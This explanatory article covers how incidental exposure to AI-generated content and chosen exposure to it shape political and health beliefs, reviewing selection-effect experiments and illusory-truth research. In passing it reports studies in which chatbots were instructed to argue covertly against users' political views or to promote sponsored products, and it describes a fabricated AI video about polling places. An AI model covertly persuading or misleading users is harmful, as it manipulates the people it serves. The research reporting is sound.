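# Incidental and chosen exposure to AI-generated content: how each changes political and health beliefs

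## What incidental and chosen exposure mean

Incidental exposure is contact with content a person was not looking for, and chosen exposure is contact with content the person looked for or picked over something else. Researchers in news and health communication drew this distinction well before generative AI, because an article someone looks for may affect them differently from one they come across by chance. AI-generated content reaches people both ways. It appears in social media feeds and above search results, and people also choose to start conversations with chatbots. The two kinds of exposure may change political and health beliefs to different degrees, and they reach different numbers of people.

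Suppose a woman named Ruth opens a video app at breakfast to look for recipes. Between two recipe videos, she sees her state's governor announce that polling places will close early. The clip is fake, made with an AI video generator. At lunch she searches the web to find out whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and reads the AI summary at the top of the page. In the afternoon she asks a chatbot for help with her household budget. The chatbot drafts one and adds that a universal basic income (a regular cash payment from the state to everyone) would discourage people from working. In the evening she asks the same chatbot what a measure on the local ballot would do.

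Much of this day is ordinary in the United States. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February for the Pew Research Center, a polling organization. Six in ten said they read AI search summaries. About half used chatbots, and about four in ten used them to search for information, though only 13% used them to get news. Reading a summary takes a small decision, but coming across one takes none. Pew's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that 65% of adults come across the summaries at least sometimes, and 45% do so often or extremely often.

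### Incidental, chosen and forced exposure

The Reuters Institute's *Social Media and Incidental Exposure* defines incidental exposure as situations where people "end up consuming something while intending to do something else." *A model of technology incidental learning effects* uses the same criterion for incidental learning, which occurs when someone pursuing another goal, such as entertainment, encounters information that changes their thinking or behavior. Exposure doesn't require that change, so Ruth was incidentally exposed to the governor's clip whether or not she believed it.

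Experiments on persuasion usually use forced exposure, which is neither incidental nor chosen. Researchers assign the content, and participants read it or talk with a chatbot because that is the task. This is a good way to learn how a message affects the people who receive it, but it doesn't show who would have received the message in ordinary life or how closely they would have read it.

### The three parts of a choice

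People can choose the topic, source, and message of what they read, and they often choose one of these without the others. Ruth's four encounters differ in which of these she chose.

| Encounter | Did she choose the topic? | Did she choose the source? | Did she choose the message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated clip in the feed | No | No, unless she follows the account | No |
| AI summary above search results | Yes | No | No |
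| Chatbot's aside about basic income | No | Yes | No |
| Question about the ballot measure | Yes | Yes | Only through how she words the question |

The search summary is the easiest of the four to misclassify as a chosen exposure. Ruth typed the query and wanted an answer, but she did not choose its source. In Google's version, the company's family of AI models, Gemini, writes the summary from indexed web pages, and Google places it at or near the top of the results with links to its sources (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Overviews*). More than two billion people use the feature each month. A person who would have clicked on a hospital's website may read Gemini's summary of several websites instead.

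The chatbot's aside is the reverse case. Ruth chose the chatbot, and may well trust it with her budget, but she did not bring up basic income. The summary and the aside are both unrequested AI content, meaning AI output that appears inside a task the person chose. Because the term covers a wide range of cases, a finding about summaries may not apply to asides.

The message is the hardest part to choose. Even when Ruth asks about the ballot measure, she doesn't know the answer's slant until she reads it. She can steer the answer a little, for example by asking why the measure is a bad idea, which is likely to bring up objections. To choose a message outright, a person has to know something about it beforehand, from a headline, a thumbnail or a commentator's reputation. That knowledge allows selective exposure, the tendency to pick content that fits one's existing views or interests. Someone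 who doesn't know what a chatbot will reply has less opportunity for this than someone scanning partisan headlines.

### Why feeds blur the line

A ranked feed makes the distinction between incidental and chosen exposure less clear, because a user's past choices help decide what appears unasked. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) analyzed the viewing histories of 220 TikTok users and estimated that, after allowing for noise in the measure, 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos were recommended based on a user's existing interests. The rest may have reflected general popularity or the platform's attempts to find out what else a user would watch.

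Feeds can respond to behavior that doesn't look much like choosing. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) compared the recommendations to a test user with those to a control user. When the test user watched videos, the two feeds diverged by about 2% if the videos were random and slightly less if they matched preset hashtags. Likes acted as a signal of taste only when they followed a defined interest. So if Ruth lingers over the governor's clip because something about it seems off, she may get more clips like it. The exact figures deserve little weight, since the same study found that earlier audits of TikTok reproduce poorly and go out of date quickly.

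In *Attracting the news*, Thorson (2020) disputes, because of the role algorithms play, that incidental exposure on social media is accidental or that it can be separated conceptually from intentional exposure. Thorson proposes the metaphor of attraction instead, in which some people's feeds pull in news and other people's do not.

The objection is a good reason not to call this exposure "accidental." Two people who open the same app for recipes do not have the same chance of seeing a political clip, and the one who sees it probably already cares more about politics. The objection is weaker against a definition based on the person's goal at the time. Ruth was looking for recipes, however her viewing history had shaped her feed, and a researcher can ask about her goal or set it in an experiment. Still, people who see AI-generated political content in their feeds are not a random sample of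 the public, so a simple comparison with people who did not see it will mislead.

### Seeking, scanning and processing

Health researchers call chosen exposure "seeking" and incidental exposure "scanning." *Information Seeking and Scanning*, a reference chapter on media effects, defines seeking as a deliberate attempt to get information from selected sources to fill a gap in one's knowledge, and scanning as the less deliberate acquisition of information during routine contact with media and other people. People can later recall what they scanned if given a minimal prompt, so a post they scrolled past without reading would not count as scanning.

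*Examining the Dimensions of Cancer-Related Information Seeking and Scanning Behavior* (2007) reports interviews with people in a large metropolitan area about their decisions on cancer prevention and screening. Scanning was common, especially for information about screening tests. Seeking was less common, and most people who sought information also scanned. Yet participants were much more likely to credit their decisions to information they had sought. This fits the intuition that chosen exposure has a stronger effect, but it is weak evidence, because people remember looking something up and may not notice that passing remarks had already made them favor the test or prompted them to look it up.

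Matthes, Nanz, Stubenvoll and colleagues (2020), in *Processing news on social media*, proposed the Political Incidental News Exposure Model (PINE), which divides incidental exposure into two levels. At the first level, a person glances at an item and checks whether it is relevant to them. If it is, they move to the second level and process it intentionally; if not, they scroll on. Dreston and Neubaum, in *How incidental and intentional news exposure in social media*, explain that people put little mental effort into items they judge irrelevant, so they should learn little from them.

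A person can therefore make a choice after coming across content as well as before. Ruth did not look for the governor's clip, but if she votes after work she may decide at a glance that it concerns her, then watch it twice and read the comments, which is close to what a seeker does. In their model, Matthes and colleagues assume that processing affects outcomes such as political knowledge and participation more strongly than glancing does, but researchers have to test this. *Scanning vs. thorough processing the news*, by Nanz, Kaskeleviciute and colleagues, examines what leads people to one level or the other.

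PINE also distinguishes two kinds of incidental exposure. Someone may come across political news while not looking for any, as Ruth did among the recipes, or while looking for other political news, as when a search for election results turns up a clip about immigration. In the second case, the person already has politics in mind and may be more likely to find the clip relevant.

"Scanning" means different things in the two fields. In the PINE model, Matthes and colleagues use "passive scanning" for the first-level glance, which may leave nothing the person can recall. In the health literature, scanning means picking up information that one can later recall. A claim that scanning has no effect could therefore be true in one field's sense and false in the other's.

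### Beliefs, attitudes and behavior

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that polling places will close early or that ibuprofen is safe to take with a particular medicine. An attitude is a favorable or unfavorable view of something, such as basic income. Behavior is what the person does, such as voting, staying home or taking a pill. Content can change one of these without changing the others. For example, a person might believe that polling places will close early and still vote.

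Experiments differ in whether they measure beliefs, attitudes or behavior. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) collects examples, nearly all from forced exposure. When people discussed trivia questions with an AI system, their beliefs about the right answer shifted by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 after they talked with another person. Conversations about policy issues moved attitudes by 12 points. In a sabotage experiment with 108 participants, which measured behavior, the AI raised people's error rate on a task by 40 points. These figures don't show that behavior is the easiest to change, because the tasks and scales have little in common.

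Dreston and Neubaum measured voting intentions rather than actual votes. They also distinguished what people know from how knowledgeable they feel. In their pre-election survey of 1,223 social media users, people who sought out news felt more knowledgeable, while incidental exposure had no direct link to that feeling. The survey cannot show whether seeking out news caused the feeling, since people who already feel well informed may also seek out more news.

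*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) observed behavior directly. Participants shopped for a book, and one in five of the books on display was sponsored, so random picking would have led to a sponsored choice about 20% of the time. Some participants received a persuasive-intent disclosure, a notice that a message or chatbot is trying to change the reader's mind. (An AI-origin label identifies content as AI-made without stating its aim.) The disclosure in this study said that the chatbot would promote certain products, but more than half of the participants who received it still picked a sponsored book. Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as those it had not. Participants who shopped by chat enjoyed the experience more than those who used a search page, but they were no more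 confident that the book would suit them.

### Units of effect

Researchers often report changes in percentage points or in points on a scale from 0 to 100, such as a rating of agreement. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If the share of a group that believes a false claim rises from 40% to 44%, it has risen by four percentage points, which is a 10% increase.

The standard deviation, or SD, measures how spread out a group's answers are. When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. Dividing an effect by the SD lets researchers compare studies that use different questionnaires. If ratings on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25, a message that raises the average by 5 points has an effect of 0.2 SD. The same 5 points would be 0.5 SD in a group with an SD of 10.

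*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compares covert and open persuasion by chatbots. Researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform for eight weeks. Some had a chatbot instructed to argue covertly against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end a random subset of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a bell curve, the covert arguments would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile, and the open conversation would move them to about the 64th.

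These two numbers also average over different amounts of exposure. Everyone in the open-conversation subset received one exposure, the conversation itself. The covert chatbot argued only when it had an opening, so its figure probably combines people who met many arguments with people who met few or none. The tenfold gap therefore partly reflects how much persuasion people received, and the comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of a single aside.

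A per-exposure effect is the average change that one exposure causes among those who received it: if a conversation moves its participants from an average of 50 to an average of 60 on a 100-point scale, the per-exposure effect is 10 points. A total effect is the average change across a whole population, including the people whom the content never reached. In the simplest case, where each person reached has one exposure and nobody else is affected,

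total effect = share of the population reached × per-exposure effect.

If 2,000 of a town's 100,000 adults have that conversation, the town's average shifts by 0.2 points. If a clip in the feed moves each viewer by only 1 point but reaches 60,000 of the adults, the average shifts by 0.6 points.

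## How experiments separate the effect of content from the effect of choosing it

A researcher might estimate a per-exposure effect by comparing people who saw some content with people who did not. Suppose a survey finds that people who asked a chatbot about a ballot measure support it by 12 points more than people who never asked. The chatbot may have persuaded them, but people who already liked the measure may also have been more likely to ask, in which case some or all of the 12-point gap existed before they used the chatbot. Because people sort themselves into the exposed and unexposed groups, the groups differ for reasons other than exposure, a problem social scientists call self-selection. A researcher can adjust for age and party, but not for differences that nobody measured.

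Forced exposure solves this problem. If a coin flip decides who reads an article, readers and non-readers are alike on average beforehand, so a later gap between them comes from the article or from chance. However, the experiment yields one average for everyone, mixing people who would have read the article anyway with people who would never have opened it. Leeper (2016) recounts in *How does treatment self-selection affect inferences about political communication?* that the psychologist Carl Hovland made this point in 1959, observing that everyone in an experiment receives the message, while in ordinary life only people who expose themselves to it do.

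Chosen exposure reaches people who want the content, while incidental exposure also reaches people who would have passed it over if offered it. To compare the two, a researcher therefore needs separate estimates of the content's effect on people who would choose it and on people who would not.

### The two-option method

*Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection* (Gaines and Kuklinski, 2011) proposes an experiment that estimates the effect of content separately for people who would choose it and people who would not. Researchers randomly assign participants to three groups. The treated group receives the content, the control group receives something else, such as an unrelated video, and each member of the choice group picks one or the other. Call the groups' average outcomes T, C and S (for "self-selected"), and let a be the share of the choice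 group that picks the content.

Start with the choice group and the control group. People who wouldn't pick the content go without it in both, so their average outcome should be the same in both. Only the choosers differ, because they received the content in the choice group and not in the control group. Choosers make up a share a of each group, so

S − C = a × effect on choosers, which gives effect on choosers = (S − C) / a.

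Now take the treated group and the choice group. Choosers received the content in both, while non-choosers received it only in the treated group. Non-choosers make up a share 1 − a, so

T − S = (1 − a) × effect on non-choosers, which gives effect on non-choosers = (T − S) / (1 − a).

Suppose the content is a chatbot conversation about the ballot measure, and the outcome is support for the measure on a 100-point scale. Average support is 56 in the treated group, 50 in the control group and 51 in the choice group, where a quarter of people pick the conversation. The effect on choosers is (51 − 50) / 0.25 = 4 points, and the effect on non-choosers is (56 − 51) / 0.75, or about 6.7 points. Their weighted average, 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 6.7, is about 6 points, which matches T − C.

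Here is one set of averages that would produce these figures:

| Group | Choosers (25%) | Non-choosers (75%) | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: nobody has the conversation | 56 | 48 | 50 |
| Choice: only choosers have it | 60 | 48 | 51 |
| Treated: everybody has it | 60 | 54.7 | 56 |

In the choice group, people who had the conversation are 12 points above people who did not, as in the imaginary survey. But 8 of those points also appear in the control row, so the conversation added only 4. Making the conversation available to anyone who wants it raises the group's average by 1 point (S − C), while giving it to everyone, wanted or not, raises the average by 6.

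### What the formulas assume

The calculation depends on random assignment, which makes the share of people who would choose the message about the same in all three groups, and on participants not influencing one another. It also assumes, more doubtfully, that a message affects a person the same way whether they chose it or had to read it.

The same content may affect people differently when they choose it than when it is assigned, since someone who picks an article may read it more closely and someone who has to read it may resent it. Suppose that half of the 4-point effect on choosers came from the act of picking, so that the same people would have moved only 2 points if researchers had assigned them the conversation. Non-choosers must then have moved about 7.3 points, not 6.7, to bring the treated group's average to 56. The formulas would therefore overstate what the content does to choosers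 and understate what it does to everyone else. The method separates the effects on these two groups but doesn't measure what choosing itself adds.

The formulas also magnify chance errors. Suppose each group has 200 people and answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. The difference between two group averages then has a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, of 2.5 points. Dividing by 0.25 raises that to 10 points, much larger than an effect of 4 points. The error grows as fewer people choose the content.

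Gaines and Kuklinski's own experiment, on political attack ads, produced imprecise estimates. *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, a software package, reproduces the analysis. Among Democrats, the ad lowered ratings of the Republican candidate John McCain by an estimated 10 points for people who would choose to watch it, and raised them by an estimated 1 point for people who would not. The standard errors were about 10 and 7 points, so neither estimate is distinguishable from zero.

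Leeper tried the method on a policy question with 879 Americans. A random third had to read a short argument either for or against requiring power companies to use renewable energy. The others saw two headlines, "Renewable Energy Rules Beneficial" and "Renewable Energy Rules Ineffective", and picked one. Reading the favorable argument instead of the unfavorable one raised support by 12 points on a 100-point scale among people inclined to pick the favorable one, and by 1 point among people inclined to pick the unfavorable one. Leeper takes this as a sign that the average effect of forced exposure can hide large differences between people. But the 1-point estimate has a standard error of 10, so people who preferred the unfavorable argument may have been persuaded just as much.

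The same experiment gave a firmer result about which arguments people choose. Leeper told some participants that the law would take effect immediately and influence their energy bills, and told others that it was unlikely to affect them. In the first group, 88% picked the argument that matched their earlier opinion, compared with 63% in the second. Whether someone is a "chooser" therefore depends on circumstances as well as on the person. For example, someone might ignore a post about a ballot measure in June but look the measure up in November, when the vote is near.

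### Adding entertainment to the menu

Leeper's participants could pick either side of an argument, but they could not avoid the subject, as most people can in daily life. The political scientists Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson tested how partisan television affects viewers who would rather watch entertainment, in experiments for their 2013 book *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* In one design, half of the participants had to watch a liberal, conservative or entertainment program, and the other half chose among the three. In the other, participants first said what they would prefer to watch, and the researchers then assigned programs at random.

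Each design has a limitation. De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019) point out in *Persuading the enemy* that Arceneaux and Johnson analyzed the free-choice half as a single group, so they could not isolate the effect on people who would choose a particular program. Beliefs in a free-choice group will tend to change less than in a forced one simply because many of its members pick entertainment. The other design estimates the effect for each preference group, but the estimates are valid only if people's stated preferences match what they would really choose.

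De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues combined the two designs. They recruited 7,298 Americans for an online survey, aiming to match the adult population on education, gender, age, region and income. Early in the survey, participants said which of three sources they would pick for a news article: Fox News, a conservative cable network; MSNBC, a liberal one; or the Food Network, a cooking channel. They then answered unrelated questions and did other tasks, so that their first answer would have less influence on what they did later. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to forced exposure, where they were equally likely to get a Fox, MSNBC or Food Network article. The other half chose which of the three to read.

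The researchers adapted the articles from real online stories. The Fox and MSNBC versions discussed the effects of legalizing marijuana and were nearly identical, except that the Fox text opposed legalization and the MSNBC text supported it. The Food Network articles covered topics such as saving money on groceries. Afterwards everyone answered ten questions about marijuana and drug policy, and the researchers combined the answers into an index. Higher scores on a 100-point version of the index mean more opposition to legalization.

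In the free-choice half, people who preferred and read Fox scored 16 points higher than people who preferred and read MSNBC, a gap of 0.72 SD. In the forced half, reading Fox instead of MSNBC raised the average score by only 3.4 points. So most of the gap between the two audiences was there before they read a word. The *Supplementary Appendix for “Persuading the Enemy”* breaks the effect down by stated preference, with 95% confidence intervals, which give the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data:

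| Stated preference | Effect of reading Fox instead of MSNBC (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Food Network | 4.4 | 1.2 to 7.6 |
| Fox News | 3.5 | 0.4 to 6.6 |
| MSNBC | 1.8 | −1.4 to 5.0 |

The effects are statistically significant for people who preferred the Food Network or Fox, but not for those who preferred MSNBC. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues conclude that partisan media are most likely to persuade people who prefer entertainment.

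That conclusion is stronger than these numbers support. One effect can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them is not significant. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference in effect between the Food Network group and the MSNBC group at 2.6 points, with an interval from about −1.9 to 7.1. The difference between the Food Network group and the Fox group is under 1 point. The experiment gives good evidence that an article can persuade people who would not have chosen it, but weak evidence that it persuades them more than it persuades people who like such articles. The true differences could be larger than the measured ones if some participants misreported their preferences at random, because each group would then include people who belonged in another.

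The 4.4 points are the difference between two articles that argue for opposite sides, not the effect of one article. Among people who preferred the Food Network, those who had to read the food article averaged 35.7, compared with 37.0 for the Fox article and 32.6 for the MSNBC article. Relative to the food article, the Fox article raised the average by about 1 point and the MSNBC article lowered it by about 3. A political post in a feed usually replaces something unrelated, so these smaller figures are closer to the effect of a single exposure.

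De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues used the estimated effects to calculate that the gap between the two audiences would have shrunk from 16 points to 10 if Fox and MSNBC readers in the free-choice half had swapped outlets. They found no sign that opposing articles backfired. However, participants who preferred MSNBC were 7.5 points less willing to share or discuss the article after reading Fox than after reading MSNBC, though these were stated intentions, not actual sharing. The results on opinions largely held up in further experiments about military strikes on the Islamic State, fracking and charter schools.

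Data in the appendix also partly test the doubtful assumption that choosing an article adds nothing to its effect. People who preferred Fox scored 44.2 when they chose the Fox article and 45.4 when the researchers assigned it. For MSNBC the scores were 28.3 and 29.1, and for the Food Network 35.1 and 35.7. None of these differences is statistically significant. Choosing the article seems to have made little difference to its effect, at least in a survey where everyone had to read something.

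### When stated preferences are wrong

With three options, the simple formulas no longer work. Suppose the participants assigned to read Fox average 39 points. In the free-choice half, 40% pick Fox, and they average 45 after reading it. The 60% of assigned participants who would not have picked Fox must then average 35. Some of them would have picked MSNBC and the others the Food Network. If these two groups are equally large, averages of 30 and 40 fit the data as well as 35 and 35, so the experiment cannot determine either group's average.

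People in the forced half don't get to choose, so researchers sort them by what they said they would choose. This works only if people who say they would choose the Food Network respond like people who really would. In the free-choice half, between 81% and 84% of each preference group picked the article they had named, so 16% to 19% did not.

*Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* (Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2019) shows how much a researcher can conclude when people's stated choices may differ from their actual ones. The method first finds the smallest and largest effects consistent with the data, without further assumptions about the opinions of people whose stated and actual choices differ. The true effect lies between these two bounds. The method then narrows the bounds by limiting how wrong the stated preferences can be. The limit, ρ (the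 Greek letter rho), is the largest difference allowed between the average response of people who say they would choose a source and that of people who actually would. At ρ = 0, the bounds meet at the simple estimate, which treats stated preferences as real choices.

The worst-case bounds for the marijuana articles are too wide to show the direction of any effect on opinion. For people who would choose the Food Network, the bounds include zero once ρ reaches 2 points, or 1 point after allowing for chance. So the finding that partisan articles persuade people who prefer entertainment depends on the stated and actual preference groups differing by no more than a point or two.

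About a quarter of the people who actually picked the food article, 251 of 1,060, had earlier named Fox or MSNBC. If those 251 differed from the rest by 8 or 9 points after reading a given article, that alone would separate the averages by about 2 points. A difference of 8 or 9 points is possible, since the Fox and MSNBC audiences stand 16 points apart. But some of the 251 had named Fox and others MSNBC, so their differences would partly cancel out. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues judge their findings robust to "reasonable – but not large" violations of the assumption, which seems fair.

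The bounds are sometimes more informative. Knox and colleagues tested their method on 3,023 Americans, using clips from Fox, MSNBC and two entertainment shows. Among people who would choose a political show from their own side, watching it made them more likely to say they would discuss the clip with a friend than watching entertainment did, even at the least favorable end of the bounds. Stated preferences need checking, because 22% of the people in this experiment who said they would pick the other side's show picked something else.

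### Later experiments

Recording what people read is a more direct check on their stated preferences. *Media Measurement Matters*, by Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues, repeated the design in 2018 with 3,513 American adults, nearly all of whom had agreed to let a company record their web browsing. People who leaned toward entertainment were open to persuasion by both Fox and MSNBC, whether their preferences were measured by survey answers or browsing records. For regular consumers of partisan news, the two measures gave different results. Survey answers suggested that the other side's articles could persuade them, but browsing records suggested that little did, and that what did came mostly from their own side. The result for people who prefer entertainment is therefore more credible, and there is less reason to hope for a narrower gap between partisan audiences.

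Another problem is that who counts as a chooser depends on what else the experiment offers. In *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, Srinivasan (2025) argues that a more attractive alternative draws more people away from the political content, which changes the make-up of both choosers and non-choosers and could even reverse the conclusion. When De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues offered several entertainment options in a pretest, so many people picked entertainment that a full experiment would have needed a far larger and more expensive sample. A phone offers many more alternatives than the pretest did, so most people who see a given political post there are probably non-choosers.

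Srinivasan asks people how much money they would need to watch a one-minute ad, instead of offering them a menu of choices. Each answer is compared with a randomly drawn payment, and only people who asked for less than the payment watch the ad and get paid, so it makes sense to answer honestly. People who ask for less are counted as more willing to watch. In a 2025 experiment with 823 Americans, an ad against gun control reduced support for gun control by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and the effect was about the same whether people were eager or reluctant to watch. An ad in favor of gun control didn't change support. It raised the priority people gave to gun laws, but only among the third who were most willing to watch, and that effect was barely statistically significant.

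The results of these experiments differ on who is easier to persuade. In Leeper's, the apparent effect was larger on people inclined to pick the message. In the marijuana experiment, it was slightly larger on people inclined to avoid politics. Srinivasan found one ad that worked regardless of how willing people were to see it and another that worked only on those who were willing. Most of these differences could be due to chance, so they don't yet establish a general rule.

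All of this research concerns content made by people. Srinivasan reviews earlier choice experiments, from medical trials to partisan television, and names none on AI-generated content. The method would suit AI-generated content well. Researchers could assign some people to ask a chatbot about a ballot measure, assign others to an unrelated task, and let the rest choose between the two. With only two options, the simple formulas would be enough. The results might differ from those for Fox and MSNBC, because readers who pick Fox have a good idea of which side the article will take, while people who ask a chatbot often don't know which side its answer will take. People who choose the chatbot may therefore do so because the topic interests them, not because they expect to agree.

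### Attention

De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues call entertainment-lovers who read a partisan article "inadvertent" consumers and compare their experience to a chance encounter. But these participants saw a single article in a survey, followed by questions, whereas someone who comes across the same article between two recipe videos can scroll past after a few words of the headline. Srinivasan did more to secure attention, paying participants only if they correctly answered two questions about the ad.

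An article can have a much smaller effect in a feed than in an experiment where everyone reads it. Suppose it moves non-choosers, the people who wouldn't have chosen it, by 3 points if they read it, but only one in ten stops to read it in a feed and the others take nothing from it. The average effect on non-choosers who come across it is then 0.3 points. A chosen article loses much less of its effect, because people who click on something usually mean to read at least part of it. So content could persuade non-choosers more than choosers in an experiment and still persuade non-choosers less than choosers outside it.

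The marijuana experiment measured opinions right after the reading, and some of the effect may have faded within days. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such effects fade and whether they build up when people see partisan articles repeatedly.

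## How attention and repetition affect what people take from content they did not seek

A post in a feed can change what someone believes only if the app shows it and the person notices what it is about and stops to read or watch it. Later the person has to remember the claim, and may or may not remember who made it. Suppose the fake clip of Ruth's governor appears in 1,000 feeds. Perhaps 400 people notice that it is about voting, and 100 of them watch it through. The next day, 40 of those 100 can repeat the claim, and 15 of the 40 can also say that it came from an account they had never heard of.

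Researchers measure at different points along this path, which explains some of the disagreement between their results. A survey of what people came across would find at most the 40 who remember the clip. A forced-exposure experiment starts from the 100 who watch, because every participant has to watch. Neither method counts the 300 people who noticed the subject and scrolled on, though a glance might be enough to make the claim seem familiar the next time they see it. The 25 who remember the claim but not the account no longer have the doubtful source as a reason to discount it.

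### News that people did not look for

Nanz and Matthes (2022), in *Democratic consequences of incidental exposure to political information*, pooled 106 samples with more than 100,000 respondents. In one-time surveys, people who reported more incidental exposure also used more news, knew more about politics, participated in it more, and expressed and discussed their views more often. In panel studies, which question the same people at least twice, these links were much smaller but still statistically significant.

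Much of the link between incidental exposure and political knowledge in one-time surveys probably comes from self-selection. Suppose that in March, people who often come across political news answer 6.0 of ten quiz questions correctly, and everyone else answers 4.8. In June, the same two groups score 6.3 and 4.9. The March survey alone would show a gap of 1.2 questions, but the first group gained only 0.2 more than the second by June. The 1.2-question gap was already there in March, perhaps because people who care about politics follow accounts that post about it, or because they are better at recognizing and recalling political posts.

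Panels can also understate the effect. They miss whatever people learned before the first survey, and three months may be too short for much to change. People are poor at reporting what they scrolled past, and random errors in those reports tend to make real effects look smaller. The true effect on knowledge probably lies between the panel and one-time survey estimates, but closer to the panel's, since political interest explains so much of the gap in one-time surveys.

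Nanz and Matthes found a stronger link between incidental exposure and knowledge in experiments than in surveys, but no significant link with discussion or participation in the experiments. This makes sense if experiments typically show people a news item and ask about its contents soon afterwards. A person can learn from one post that a vote is on Tuesday, but developing a habit of discussing politics takes longer, if it happens at all.

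Amsalem and Zoizner (2023), in *Do people learn about politics on social media?*, examined whether people learn about politics from social media in general. Across 76 studies with 442,136 participants, they found no evidence of learning in observational studies and small gains in experiments. The pattern held across platforms, countries, periods and types of knowledge. Part of the apparent conflict with the first meta-analysis comes from what each measured. Time on social media includes looking at recipes and friends' photographs, whereas questions about incidental exposure ask only about the political items a person noticed. Both meta-analyses found more learning in experiments than in surveys, which suggests that people can learn from a political post when it gets their attention but often don't in ordinary use.

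Kobayashi, Hoshino and Suzuki (2017), in *Inadvertent Learning on a Portal Site*, ran a three-month experiment that varied the mix of news and entertainment headlines on a major portal, a site that many people open first when they go online. When the portal showed more news, people who preferred entertainment kept using it and learned from the news, which narrowed the knowledge gap between them and news seekers. The effect was still there two months after the experiment ended, and the researchers also saw signs that it led to further learning. These findings go against one theory that people who prefer entertainment avoid news once they have plenty of choice, and so fall further behind.

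People may learn about politics from reading headlines without clicking on them. Yahoo! JAPAN's *「Yahoo!ニュース」は政治に関する知識の学習に効果的* (2013), a press release on an earlier survey by the company and Kobayashi, reports such learning among people who saw headlines on the company's front page. The survey took place around the 2012 general election, and 1,030 people completed both rounds. It is weaker evidence than the later experiment because it had no random assignment, and the company had an interest in the result.

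Most AI-generated content appears in settings less favorable to this kind of learning. A portal shows much the same headlines to everyone, while a ranked feed shows politics mainly to people who already follow it. A project described in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, found that news on Yahoo! JAPAN narrowed the country's political knowledge gap but election campaigning on social media in 2013 did not.

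### Why repeated claims seem truer

People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have met it before, a tendency psychologists call the illusory truth effect. It first appeared in a 1977 experiment in which students rated the truth of 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements came up in every session and others only once. The students gave higher ratings to the repeated statements, true and false alike. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people take that ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth.

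*Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* describes an open database of raw data from such experiments. The current version of TED covers 56 studies with about 12,000 participants. Across the 49 studies suitable for pooling, repetition raised truth judgments by 0.70 SD (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.84). The same comparison gave 0.49 in a 2010 meta-analysis. The newer figure comes only from studies with public data, which may not be typical.

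The 0.70 SD effect of repeating a sentence can't be compared directly with the effect of the open chatbot conversation about basic income, which moved attitudes by 0.36 SD. The SD for repetition is the spread of people's average ratings over dozens of statements, which is much narrower than the spread of their answers to a single question. The raw changes are easier to interpret. On a 100-point scale of truth, new statements average about 50 and repeated ones about 58. When people can only answer true or false, the estimates in TED imply that a typical participant judges about 50% of new statements true and 65% of repeated ones.

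Repetition can have a much larger effect on belief. In *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media contexts* (Stump, Hartmann and Klauer, 2026), 165 people rated how interesting they found a series of statements, such as the false claim that women get hiccups more often than men. After a five-minute break, they saw those statements again, mixed with new ones, in posts designed to look like Instagram's, and judged whether each was true. The statistical model's estimates work out to about 54% "true" answers for new statements and 89% for repeated ones. Showing like counts did not detectably change the effect of repetition, although people were less likely to believe a new claim with few likes than one with many.

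Stump and colleagues tested repetition under conditions close to the most favorable for it. They chose neutral statements that most people knew too little to check and that had produced the repetition effect before. Participants read and rated every statement, then judged it only a few minutes later. In a feed, people skip most posts and may not see a claim again for weeks.

#### Delay, implausible claims and accuracy

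Repetition can make claims seem truer for weeks. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) cites evidence of the effect after a month. But three quarters of the judging sessions in TED took place on the same day as the first exposure, with an average wait of under four minutes, so the pooled figures are much better evidence of the effect after a few minutes than after a few weeks.

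Bowes and Fazio list studies in which repetition also raised belief in statements that were highly implausible or contradicted what participants knew. But the effect is strongest when people are unsure. The claim that polling places will close early fits this description, because it is plausible and few people know offhand whether it is true.

People also differ a good deal in how much repetition affects them. In TED, repetition raises truth ratings by an average of 8 points on the 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of about 10 between people. If those differences follow a bell curve, about one person in five rates repeated statements as no truer, or as less true.

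*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025) reports that repetition does not make claims seem truer when people concentrate on accuracy. Someone looking for recipes is probably not checking whether a passing headline is true, while someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction usually wants a correct answer. Repetition could therefore affect beliefs more in incidental exposure than in chosen exposure, even though people pay less attention to content they did not seek. None of these experiments compared the two directly.

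### Unread content and forgotten sources

The mere exposure effect changes how much people like something, whereas the illusory truth effect changes how much they believe it. People often come to prefer words, faces and symbols they have seen before, even when they do not remember seeing them. The marketing researcher Chris Janiszewski showed in 1993 that this could happen without deliberate attention. Participants in his experiments liked brand names and packages more after seeing them in passing while busy with something else.

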